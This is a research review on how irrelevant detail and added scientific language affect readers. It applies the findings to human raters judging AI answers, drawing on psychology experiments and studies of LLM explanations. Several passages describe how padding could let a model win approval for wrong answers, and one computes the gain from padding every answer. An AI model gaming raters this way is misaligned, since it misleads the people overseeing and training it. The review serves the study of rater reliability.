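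If scores follow a bell curve, these numbers correspond to the following pass rates with the details included, on a test that half of readers would pass without them.

| Meta-analysis | Average loss in standard deviations | Pass rate with details |
|---|---|---|
| Rey, recall | 0.30 | 38% |
| Rey, problem-solving | 0.48 | 32% |
| Sundararajan and Adesope, all outcomes | 0.33 | 37% |
| *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, all outcomes | 0.16 | 44% |

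By the 2026 estimate, irrelevant details cause 6 in 100 readers to fail who would otherwise have passed. Suppose that noticing an error in an AI answer depends on comprehension in the same way, and that 10% of evaluators would miss a certain error in a short answer. With an effect of 0.16, about 13% would miss it in an answer padded with irrelevant detail. A teacher might reasonably ignore a change of this size, but an AI developer has more reason to care because the additional mistakes all favour padded wrong answers, and training can reinforce a small but consistent advantage.

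The lower estimate is probably safer, because some researchers suspect that journals' preference for positive results has inflated the earlier averages. The analyses also disagree about which abilities suffer most. Rey found more harm to problem-solving than to recall, whereas the 2026 analysis found the most harm to comprehension and the least to problem-solving. Six results in the 2020 analysis came from studies that tested only problem-solving, and their average was positive but not significant.

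According to ACU's summary of the 2020 analysis, the harm was greater when students could not control the pace, when details were frequent, and when the lesson was on paper rather than on a screen. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* adds that it was also greater in social studies and natural sciences, and when a detail appeared next to an informative diagram. Evaluators usually read on a screen, which should help them, but they are often under time pressure. Most of the studies used lessons of only six to twelve minutes. The university presents this as a limitation, since a typical class lasts 55 minutes, but it makes the results more relevant to evaluators, who may spend only a few minutes on an answer.

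A warning may also protect readers. Tislar and Steelman cite a 2019 experiment by Eitel and colleagues in which the details did harm only when students had not been told that the details were irrelevant. Igou and Bless similarly found that a warning removed the dilution effect.

It is less clear whether expertise protects people from irrelevant details. In *Seductive Details*, Sundararajan (2018) gave 169 people different amounts of irrelevant detail, from none to the full set. People who already knew more about the subject learned more, whatever the amount, but this doesn't show that their knowledge protected them from the effects of the details.

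### Interest, length and time

Readers may have remembered less because the added details gave them more to read, not because the details were interesting. The three extra sentences in Garner and colleagues' insect text lengthened it by more than 30%, and those in the lightning text added about 27%.

Johnston tested this by writing two longer versions of each text. His basic lightning text had 641 words. The longer versions each had 911, one with interesting details added and the other with dull ones, such as the fact that skyscrapers are the tallest objects in cities. He did the same with a text about white dwarf stars. On average, students recalled 28% of the basic text's content when they read it alone, 24% when it came with dull details and 20% when it came with interesting ones. By these figures, length accounts for about half of the loss and interest for the rest. The split is uncertain,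 because neither four-point drop was clearly significant when Johnston compared students, although the total drop was.

Tislar and Steelman controlled for more factors. Their students read a 987-word lesson on plate tectonics with 458 words of dull details, 464 words of interesting details at the same reading level, or no added details. Some students also received a list of learning objectives. After excluding students who had studied the subject before, the researchers found no consistent harm from the interesting details. These details lowered scores only among students with objectives, who averaged 8.8 out of 10 on the main content, against 9.4 without details and 9.6 with dull ones. Among students without objectives, those who read dull details averaged 4.4 out of 5 on problem-solving, against 3.7 for those who read no added details.

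It is odd that a list of what to learn would make people more vulnerable to distraction, and the researchers had predicted the opposite. With only about 20 students per group, this pattern could easily be chance. The test was also too easy to reveal much, since the overall average was 9 out of 10. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that interesting details always do harm, but it can't show they are harmless.

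Padding always adds words, and the extra length is part of the problem for an evaluator, though it is a confound for a psychologist studying the effect of interest. Tislar and Steelman's students read between 2.5 and 2.9 words a second, and at that pace the 270 words Johnston added would take about 100 seconds. Those students had unlimited time and spent longer on the longer lessons. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had only three minutes in total, so 100 seconds of padding would have taken up more than half their time.

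Whether a detail is interesting or just adds length still matters for predicting which padding does most harm. Sentences about payslips and salary reviews are much closer to Johnston's dull details than to stories of lightning strikes, so results from vivid details may overstate how much ordinary padding harms comprehension, at least when evaluators have plenty of time.

### From learners to evaluators

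Someone who doesn't understand how the steps of an argument connect may well be worse at noticing that one of them is wrong, but recall and problem-solving tests don't measure this. Students generally assume that a textbook is correct, while an evaluator is looking for mistakes. People also read differently for different purposes. Johnston's students spent 347 milliseconds per syllable on the important sentences when they expected to write down what they remembered, and 269 when they expected a sentence-recognition test.

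That recognition experiment is closer to evaluation. Students decided whether each of a series of statements had been in the text. Half had not, although they were on the same general topic. Students who had read the basic text wrongly accepted 9% of these, compared with 17% for those whose text included either kind of detail. The students who had read the details also answered faster on some of the true statements and tended to be less accurate on them. Johnston suggests that they were judging whether a statement sounded plausible instead of comparing it with what they had read.

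An evaluator who did the same with an AI answer would be easy to mislead, since a wrong answer can sound plausible. The dull details were as harmful here as the interesting ones, so this result is more relevant to ordinary padding than the recall scores are. But the students were relying on memory, and none had to find a mistake in an explanation.

Johnson and colleagues tested reasoning more directly. Their participants read two texts about weather patterns, one on typical seasons and one on El Niño seasons, and judged whether each of 18 conclusions followed from the two together. The average score was 9.84 without seductive details and 8.71 with them, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. If the score is the number of correct yes-or-no judgments, guessing would average 9, so the task was very hard even without the details. This study is the more useful comparison because an evaluator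 also has to judge whether a conclusion follows from what came before it. Unlike an evaluator, though, the participants could trust the texts and judged only the conclusions drawn from them.

Researchers could test this directly by putting an error into the explanation. For example, they could change the lightning text so that the top of the cloud stays warm, even though a later step depends on ice forming there. Readers could spot the contradiction without knowing any meteorology. Some would get the text alone, some with dull details and some with interesting ones, and all would mark any step that couldn't be right. Other readers would need to check a correct version with the same additions, because someone who can't follow an explanation may reject a sound one as easily as accept a faulty one.

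## How irrelevant scientific language makes explanations more convincing

The lightning and insect experiments tested what readers had learned. Other psychologists have asked readers to rate explanations, which is closer to an evaluator's job, and found that irrelevant science can raise the ratings, an effect called seductive allure. Dilution alone would lower the ratings of a mostly accurate model that padded all its answers, but irrelevant science could raise them if it makes bad explanations look better without changing how good ones look.

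### Brain scans in circular explanations

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). Participants read about psychology findings, each followed by an explanation, and rated how satisfying the explanation was from −3 to +3. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, usually the original researchers' own, while bad ones only restated the finding. Both kinds were shown with and without irrelevant neuroscience.

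*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reprints one item with slight edits. The item is about the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation is that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The circular explanation is that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. Both neuroscience versions open with the same sentence, which begins "Brain scans indicate that this 'curse' happens because of the frontal lobe brain circuitry".

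Any mental process happens somewhere in the brain, so naming the place doesn't explain why people make the mistake. The same sentence also appears in both the good and circular versions, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart.

Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings that 81 novices and 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience course gave to circular explanations. It did not raise the ratings that 48 neuroscience experts gave to circular explanations, and the experts rated good explanations lower when they contained it. All three groups still preferred good explanations to circular ones.

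It is hard to tell whether a gain on such a scale is large or small, an objection that Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* makes to the 2008 study. A more telling test is whether the neuroscience changes which of two explanations people choose.

### Neuroscience, length and jargon

The neuroscience versions in the 2008 study were also longer, so people might have liked the extra words. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) separated the effect of length from that of neuroscience by shortening some neuroscience versions and lengthening some of the others with psychological wording that added nothing to the explanation. More than 300 people rated explanations of four findings.

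| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Good or circular | 0.58 or −0.13 | 0.71 |
| With or without neuroscience | 0.34 or 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Long or short | 0.34 or 0.12 | 0.22 |

Extra length and neuroscience each raised the ratings independently. If the two gains add up, a circular explanation with both would gain 0.45 points, nearly two-thirds of a good explanation's advantage over a circular one. The length result is also relevant to AI explanations because the extra psychological wording was ordinary padding, though raters may respond differently to long explanations from an AI.

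In a second study, 130 undergraduates and 130 online workers saw a good explanation and a circular one side by side. They chose the more satisfying one or said the two were equal.

| Where the neuroscience appeared | How often people chose the good explanation |
|---|---|
| In both explanations | 72.0% |
| In neither | 63.5% |
| Only in the circular one | 51.7% |

Guessing among three options would give 33%, so people could still recognise a good explanation even in the worst condition. But adding a few irrelevant words to the circular explanation took about one choice in eight away from the good one. Most of this effect came from the undergraduates. Among the online workers, the difference between the last two rows was not significant. Undergraduates also cited the brain as a merit about twice as often when they explained their choices. One participant wrote that an explanation seemed "more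 factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff".

Raters make this same kind of choice between two AI answers, which suggests that a good plain answer is most at risk of losing when only the other answer has impressive padding. If both answers contain the same padding, it may do no harm.

The third study tested whether people were responding to jargon. One set of explanations used general terms such as "brain scans", and the other used technical ones such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". The technical terms made no difference to the ratings. The effect therefore doesn't require jargon, and telling a model to write in plain language probably wouldn't remove it.

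### Other sciences

Weisberg and colleagues describe a replication by another laboratory in which superfluous neuroscience raised ratings of explanations but superfluous social psychology did not. One possible reason for the difference is that people like reductive explanations, which refer to smaller parts or more basic processes. Neuroscience provides such explanations for psychology, as chemistry does for biology and physics does for chemistry.

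Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested whether irrelevant scientific language makes explanations more convincing in a study of 259 people across six sciences. Each explanation either stayed within its own science or included irrelevant language from the next more fundamental one, and the versions of an explanation never differed by more than four words. The irrelevant language raised the average rating from 1.04 to 1.26. Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, so quality affected ratings far more than the added language did.

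The increase was clearly significant only for psychology. It was marginal for physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, and in social science the borrowed language seemed to lower the ratings, from 1.13 to 0.90. The evidence for a preference across all the sciences is therefore rather weak.

One item, about why male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby, also shows how hard it is to write irrelevant material. The good explanation is that they are defending their territory and the bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad one is that they are looking for mates. Both reductive versions end with a sentence linking aggressive behaviour to testosterone. Experts confirmed that this sentence explains nothing more, but in the bad version it is the only mention of aggression, which is the right answer. Some readers may have given the bad explanation credit for that hint. Anyone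 testing padding in AI answers would need to check for the same problem, because a sentence that adds nothing to a correct answer may hint at the correct answer when added to a wrong one.

Prestige is another possible cause. Hopkins and colleagues' participants rated each field's rigour, difficulty and prestige. They generally rated the more basic sciences higher, so a preference for reduction and respect for prestigious fields often predict the same results. The social science result fits prestige better, since psychology is more basic than social science but people often doubt that it is scientific. The neuroscience result fits reduction better, since biological language slightly raised the ratings of neuroscience explanations even though participants ranked neuroscience above biology. The preference for reduction and the respect for prestige probably both contribute.

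People may also expect certain sciences to answer certain questions. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018), 82 participants read about findings and picked the research methods that could explain them. They mostly picked methods from the same field as the finding or from the next more basic one, and this was especially clear for psychology and neuroscience. Someone who thinks brain research is the proper way to answer questions about the mind may take any mention of the brain as a sign of a serious answer.

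### Replications and the size of the effect

The most awkward evidence for the effect comes from a classroom study in Göttingen. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to 2. Väth and colleagues report these averages.

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
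| Circular | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's rating by 0.55 points and raised the circular one's by only 0.11. This looks much more like dilution than allure. However, the students rated only one item, and the results varied so much from year to year that the pattern settled only after about 400 students, so a single class of 50 could have given a very different result.

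The same researchers then ran a preregistered online study with 430 people and all 18 of the original findings. Good explanations received an average rating of 0.89, and circular ones 0.20. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings given by less expert participants, and the gain shrank as expertise increased. Unlike the 2008 study, this one found no sign that circular explanations benefited more than good ones, but it had only about half of its planned sample and could easily have missed such a difference. Ratings depended about as much on which finding was being explained as on whether the explanation was good, so results from a handful of items, including the four in the 2015 study, may not generalise well.

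A meta-analysis that Väth and colleagues cite combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with more than 13,000 observations from non-experts. On average, irrelevant neuroscience raised their judgments of explanations by about 0.25 standard deviations. Small studies with null results seem to be missing from the literature, so the true average may be lower.

The effect also varied with the question people were asked. It averaged 0.28 standard deviations in experiments that asked how satisfying or good an explanation was, or how well people felt they understood it, but only 0.09 in experiments that asked whether people agreed with the material or found it convincing. The researchers noticed this split after looking at the data, so it needs confirmation. If it is real, irrelevant science makes people like an explanation more than it makes them believe it. Suppose 10% of evaluators would accept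 a certain wrong answer without padding. Raising their confidence by 0.09 standard deviations would increase that to about 12%, and raising it by 0.28 would increase it to about 16%. The larger effect is probably closer to what we should expect when raters choose the better of two answers, and the smaller one when they judge whether an answer is correct.

One experiment came close to testing error detection. Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) gave people a mock news article about psychological research, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. The neuroscience raised readers' sense of how well they understood the research by 0.94 standard deviations, but it didn't change their ability to find a flaw in the study. An evaluator in this position would be just as likely to notice the error, but more confident in her judgment if she missed it.

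The evidence that brain images make explanations more convincing is much weaker than the evidence for neuroscientific language. An often-cited 2008 experiment found that people judged scientific reasoning more credible when a brain image accompanied it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on this result and failed, so they ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. Combined with the original data, these gave an effect so small that it may be zero. In the original experiment, one brain image was also better evidence than the bar chart it was compared with. It accompanied a fictional study claiming that watching television improves maths because both activities use the same part of the brain. The image showed that the active areas had similar shapes and positions, while the chart gave only the total activity, so readers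 had some reason to find the image more persuasive.

### What expertise protects against

The experts in the 2008 study knew enough neuroscience to see that the additions explained nothing, and they rated good explanations lower for including them. A little knowledge seems to be less useful, since the students on the neuroscience course were more attracted to irrelevant neuroscience than the novices were, perhaps because they had just learned to look to the brain for answers.

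General education is an even less reliable predictor of who will be swayed by irrelevant scientific language. In the 2015 choice experiment, undergraduates were more easily swayed than online workers, but in Hopkins and colleagues' study, reductive language raised ratings of bad explanations more among online workers. Knowing the field also doesn't guarantee good judgment of an explanation. In Väth and colleagues' online study, the gap between ratings of good and circular explanations did not grow significantly with expertise, and some experienced academics gave circular explanations two or three points out of three.

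These results suggest that specialists would penalise irrelevant science that novices would reward, so an AI developer could hire specialists to rate answers in their own fields. But a model can produce answers in every field, and even a specialist is a novice in most of them.

### Nonsense mathematics and empty reasons

Mathematics can have a similar effect on people who don't use it much. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) recruited 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols didn't correspond to anything in the abstract.

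| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The overall gain was 4.7 points. It was at least as large among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100, so experience of reading research did not reduce it. Training in mathematics may have reduced it, but Eriksson did not test this directly, and people who choose a mathematical degree differ in other ways too. There doesn't seem to be a direct replication, so the exact figures are uncertain.

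The equation also made no sense in context, so a reader who understood it had a reason to lower the rating, whereas the brain sentences were at least about the right topic. Eriksson's result is therefore evidence about obscurity as well as irrelevance, but in the 2015 study's jargon test, obscurity added nothing. The two results are compatible if people reward whatever they take to be a sign of serious science, whether or not they can follow it.

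The best-known experiment on empty reasons is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. The experimenter gave no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

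| Reason | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Empty | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Real | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request until the favour is large enough to make them think. Popular accounts usually leave out the large favours and suggest that saying "because" is enough to make people agree.

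The groups were too small to support even the careful version of the claim. According to *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, the 33-point gain for small favours has a standard error of about 14 points. Across all favours, the gain from the empty reason was 12.5 points with a standard error of 11, which is compatible with no effect. Folkes used the same set-up in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) and failed to replicate the result in two studies, although the requests were not identical. People in that research did pay attention to content, and were less willing to help someone who didn't want to wait than someone who felt sick.

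In the copying-machine study, people decided whether to let a stranger copy five pages. Nobody rated an explanation, so the study can't show that people prefer longer ones, although both Hopkins and colleagues and Weisberg and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do. A person can also agree to such a request out of politeness, without believing that the reason was any good. It is still plausible that evaluators might approve an answer because it has the form of an explanation, but the circular explanations with neuroscience are far better evidence for this.

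### When irrelevant material attracts and when it dilutes

Irrelevant facts about tennis and house plants pulled judgments towards the middle, while irrelevant facts about the brain usually pushed them up. The simplest explanation is that readers don't see the brain facts as neutral. In the averaging model, a neutral sentence has a middling value, but a reader may give an impressive sentence a high one. Suppose a good explanation deserves 0.7 and a circular one 0.3, and a reader weights the explanation and one added sentence equally.

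| How the reader sees the added sentence | Value given to it | Good explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a sign of a good explanation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| As neutral | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| As a sign of a poor explanation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The first row matches the 2008 novices, who found circular explanations more convincing with neuroscience added but good ones no more convincing. The last row matches the experts. The Göttingen students are closest to the middle row, which might mean that by their second or third year of biology they had stopped finding brain scans impressive. On this account, allure and dilution are the same process, and which one occurs depends on how much the reader values the added sentence.

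Averaging doesn't explain all the results. It should narrow the gap between good and bad explanations when both contain the same irrelevant sentence, but in the 2015 choice experiment people did no worse when both explanations contained neuroscience (72.0%) than when neither did (63.5%). Väth and colleagues' less expert participants also seemed to give good and circular explanations a similar bonus. These results look more like a general halo effect, in which the added sentence raises the rating of the whole explanation. The difference in tasks could also matter. In the grade experiments, the irrelevant facts were evidence about a student, and nobody rated the facts themselves. In the neuroscience experiments, the added sentence was part of the explanation being rated, so readers could give it credit directly.

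The effect of padding in an AI answer therefore probably depends most on whether it resembles what the evaluator expects in a good answer to the question, which is why adding neuroscience makes psychological explanations more convincing and adding social psychology doesn't. The evaluator's knowledge also matters, since she may discount an addition she recognizes as irrelevant. So does the question she is asked, because the appeal of padding can affect a judgment of how good an answer is more than a judgment of whether it is right. Position may matter too. In the 2015 study, neuroscience had little effect on one item where it was in a separate sentence from the explanation, and the researchers suggest that this made its irrelevance easier to see.

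The bad explanations in these experiments mostly just restated a finding, so a reader could rate them generously without believing anything untrue. To approve the wrong answer in the salary example, a rater has to accept that $50,000 is the final figure. Irrelevant science may affect that judgment less, especially if the rater can do the sum.

When raters score answers on general quality, allure gives a model an incentive to pad its answers. Online workers in the study by Hopkins and colleagues rated bad explanations 0.47 points higher when they included reductive language, and good ones 0.09 points higher. A model that was right 80% of the time and padded every answer this way would gain 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.47, or about 0.17 points per answer. Under dilution alone, the same policy would lower its average score.

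## What human raters do with longer and padded AI answers

In the seductive allure experiments, psychologists wrote most of the explanations and checked that the added science was irrelevant. Researchers studying AI answers usually have less control over the text because a language model writes it, and a longer version may contain extra reasons, repetition and mistakes as well as padding. But their participants judge whether a model's answer is correct or decide whether to follow it, which is much closer to an evaluator's task.

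### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the effect of answer length on 179 people, most of them without expertise in the subjects. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The older models GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right.

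The researchers used explanations of three lengths. They set no length limit for the long ones, told the model to use as few words as possible for the short ones, and removed the reasons from the third kind, leaving only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, 95 for GPT-4o and 64 for PaLM 2. The short ones had medians of 24 to 34 words, and the ones without reasons had a median of 9. Each length came with three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure"), for nine versions in all.

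People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers without reasons, and even more confident when the explanation was long. The evidence for both differences was strong.

To find out whether the extra text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used a measure called AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one:

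AUC = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating) / (all right–wrong pairs)

An evaluator who guesses has an AUC of about 0.5, and one who always rates right answers above wrong ones has an AUC of 1. Suppose an evaluator gives three right answers ratings of 80%, 60% and 45%, and two wrong answers ratings of 70% and 40%. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher rating in four of them, so her AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

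In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, a hundred extra words of explanation made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their average score for spotting errors was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data favoured the conclusion that length made no difference to this score.

The extra confidence can do harm even if AUC stays the same. Suppose longer explanations add 15 points to every rating in the example. The right answers now get 95%, 75% and 60%, and the wrong ones 85% and 55%. The order hasn't changed, so AUC is still 0.67. But if a rating above 50% counts as approval, as it did for Wen and colleagues, the evaluator now approves both wrong answers instead of one. This resembles the halo effect in the neuroscience experiments.

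However, the study can't show that irrelevant detail causes the extra confidence, because the extra words were mostly reasons. One question was what two carts have in common after a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. One long explanation gave the correct answer, velocity, but added that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", which is impossible if they are stuck together. That claim is relevant but false, so a reader who knew physics could have used it to judge how well the model understood the problem. The flat AUC shows that these readers couldn't use the extra text, not that the text contained nothing useful.

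The statements of confidence were closer to deliberately added padding. Each question appeared about equally often with "I am sure" and "I am not sure", whatever the model's internal confidence, so within the experiment these phrases carried almost no information about whether the answer was right. They still strongly affected people's ratings, which may be why AUC was lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 that another 122 people achieved with the models' ordinary explanations. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. A few informative words can therefore help an evaluator more than a long explanation she can't check.

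People who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic were not clearly better at judging the answers. Among those who judged GPT-3.5's ordinary and modified answers, AUC was 0.60 for people who rated their own expertise above 50% and 0.58 for the rest.

### Explanations raise agreement with right and wrong answers

Other experiments compare an answer that includes an explanation with the same answer without one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no style questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, after seeing an answer from a fictional AI model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. The figures are the shares of people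 who gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When answers came with neither an explanation nor links, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more natural.

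Averaged over the versions with and without links, explanations raised people's agreement with right answers by 8.8 percentage points and with wrong answers by 6.7. The increase for wrong answers has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The explanations showed little sign of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations may still help an ordinary user. By these averages, if Theta were right 80% of the time, explanations would make people's own answers about 5.7 points more accurate (0.8 × 8.8 − 0.2 × 6.7), because agreeing with a mostly correct model usually gives the right answer. The 6.7 points matter more to a developer who trains a model on people's verdicts, because they are wrong answers that people approved.

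People's ratings of the explanations distinguished even less between right and wrong answers. On a 7-point scale for whether Theta had justified its answer well, right answers with an explanation and no links averaged 5.52, and wrong ones averaged 5.51. Without an explanation, the averages were 2.58 and 2.81. Some of that rise is expected, because an answer with no explanation can hardly rate well for justification. But raters who score answers on quality would have given the explanations for right and wrong answers about the same score.

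The time people spent suggests that many didn't read closely. One explanation about Brazil added 81 words, which would take about 30 seconds to read at the pace of Tislar and Steelman's readers. But on questions without links, explanations added an average of only 2 seconds to the time people spent when Theta was right and 10 seconds when it was wrong. People may have skimmed, or they may have read the explanation instead of thinking about the question themselves.

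That explanation also shows why experiments of this kind don't isolate the effect of padding. It gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 440 million, which is all a reader needs to settle the question. Its last sentence, about a quarter of the text, only restated the conclusion. The experiments remove the whole explanation, so they remove both the useful figures and the repetition.

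Relevant detail can expose a wrong answer. In another version, Theta answered "yes" to the Brazil question but gave populations of 213 million and 430 million, which make Brazil's share about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and people agreed with those answers less often than with wrong answers that had no explanation. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests that relevant claims, unlike padding, can help evaluators check the conclusion.

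The links worked better than the explanations. On their own, they raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, although only about 28% of people clicked on any.

### The style of an explanation

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, kept length roughly constant and varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The text appeared word by word to discourage skimming, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

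No style of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI model's predictions more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. Persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, and extremely persuasive ones had a smaller effect, which may be because the exaggerated language made people suspicious. In a later, unplanned analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

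Plain explanatory text was enough to increase reliance, and persuasive language did not increase it further. This agrees with the 2015 neuroscience study, in which technical terms were no more effective than plain ones. But the explanations contained reasons, so this is another result about explanations in general, not irrelevant ones.

### Screening real projects

Most of these participants were online workers answering questions that didn't matter to them. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with people who had a real decision to make: 228 evaluators screening 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation. According to a UMass seminar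 notice, 72 of the evaluators were experts, GPT-4 produced the recommendations, and the experiment covered 3,002 evaluator-entry pairs.

Wright (2026) quotes a later version of the paper in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* and reports that recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions. Adding explanations made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions. They became especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, and so turned down more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance. They also overruled bad recommendations less often. The researchers interpret this as evaluators accepting the explanation instead of checking for themselves.

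The panel's opinion was the standard of correctness here, and experts can reasonably disagree about which health project is promising, so a "wrong" answer is less certainly wrong than one about Brazil's population. But many answers that developers ask people to rate, such as advice or essays, are also matters of judgment. MIT Solve, which organised the competition, reported that novices gained the most from AI help, which fits the idea that people who know little do better by following a fairly good model.

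Medicine may have the same problem. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images with AI assistance. It reports that adding an explanation to the AI's recommendation could sometimes do more harm than good.

### False and illogical explanations

In the experiments so far, a wrong answer usually came with a misleading explanation, so it is hard to tell whether people responded to the claims or just to the presence of text. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, separated the effect of an AI model's verdict from that of its reasons. In their main experiment, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system,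 and could then change their ratings. In half of the design, the feedback was only a label, "this is true" or "this is false". The other half added an explanation by GPT-3. "Deceptive" refers to feedback with the wrong label, not to any aim of the model's. To produce the deceptive explanations, the researchers had the model complete a sentence such as "This is false because…" for a true headline.

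The researchers' statistical model gives these average ratings.

| Headline and label | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False, labelled false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False, labelled true | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True, labelled true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True, labelled false | 2.61 | 2.36 |

A wrong label alone moved ratings by 0.71 points for false headlines and 1.01 for true ones. Adding an explanation moved them a further 0.25 points towards the wrong label, so most of the shift came from the label itself. Another 610 people judged trivia statements, and explanations had no clear effect beyond that of the label. The reason is uncertain, but wrong labels alone shifted the trivia ratings by more than a point, which may have left little room for explanations to move them further.

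Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is less alarming than it sounds, because deceptive feedback often contradicts what people already think, while honest feedback often confirms it and gives them little reason to change a rating.

These results are about false reasons, because the researchers filtered out irrelevant and incoherent explanations. The honest and deceptive explanations also did not differ significantly in word count or reading level. The researchers did keep some logically invalid explanations, meaning ones that could be true without making the label true. People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid. For true headlines and for trivia, validity made no significant difference.

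Invalidity is the closest thing to irrelevance in this experiment, and the result suggests that readers sometimes notice when a reason doesn't support a conclusion. The two aren't the same, because an argument can fall short of proof and still be evidence. An invalid explanation also differs from the salary example in the number of reasons. It leaves the label with no support, which a reader may notice, whereas padding appears alongside other sentences that do seem to support the answer.

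People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. Because they rated their own knowledge, the result may reflect overconfidence more than expertise.

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how incorrect explanations affect people who are given correct AI answers. In the experiment, 160 people sorted photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. One group worked alone. The other three received GPT-4o's answer, which was always correct, with either no explanation, a correct explanation, or an incorrect explanation that described features of a different style. People with correct explanations got 92.5% of the buildings right, compared with 87.9% for those with the answer only, 86.0% for those with incorrect explanations, and 60.8% for those who worked alone.

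Incorrect explanations were significantly worse than correct ones, but not significantly worse than no explanation. So a false explanation did not noticeably make people more likely to accept the answer, and may have made them slightly less likely to. Participants could open a description of each style while they worked, and a few may have noticed the mismatch.

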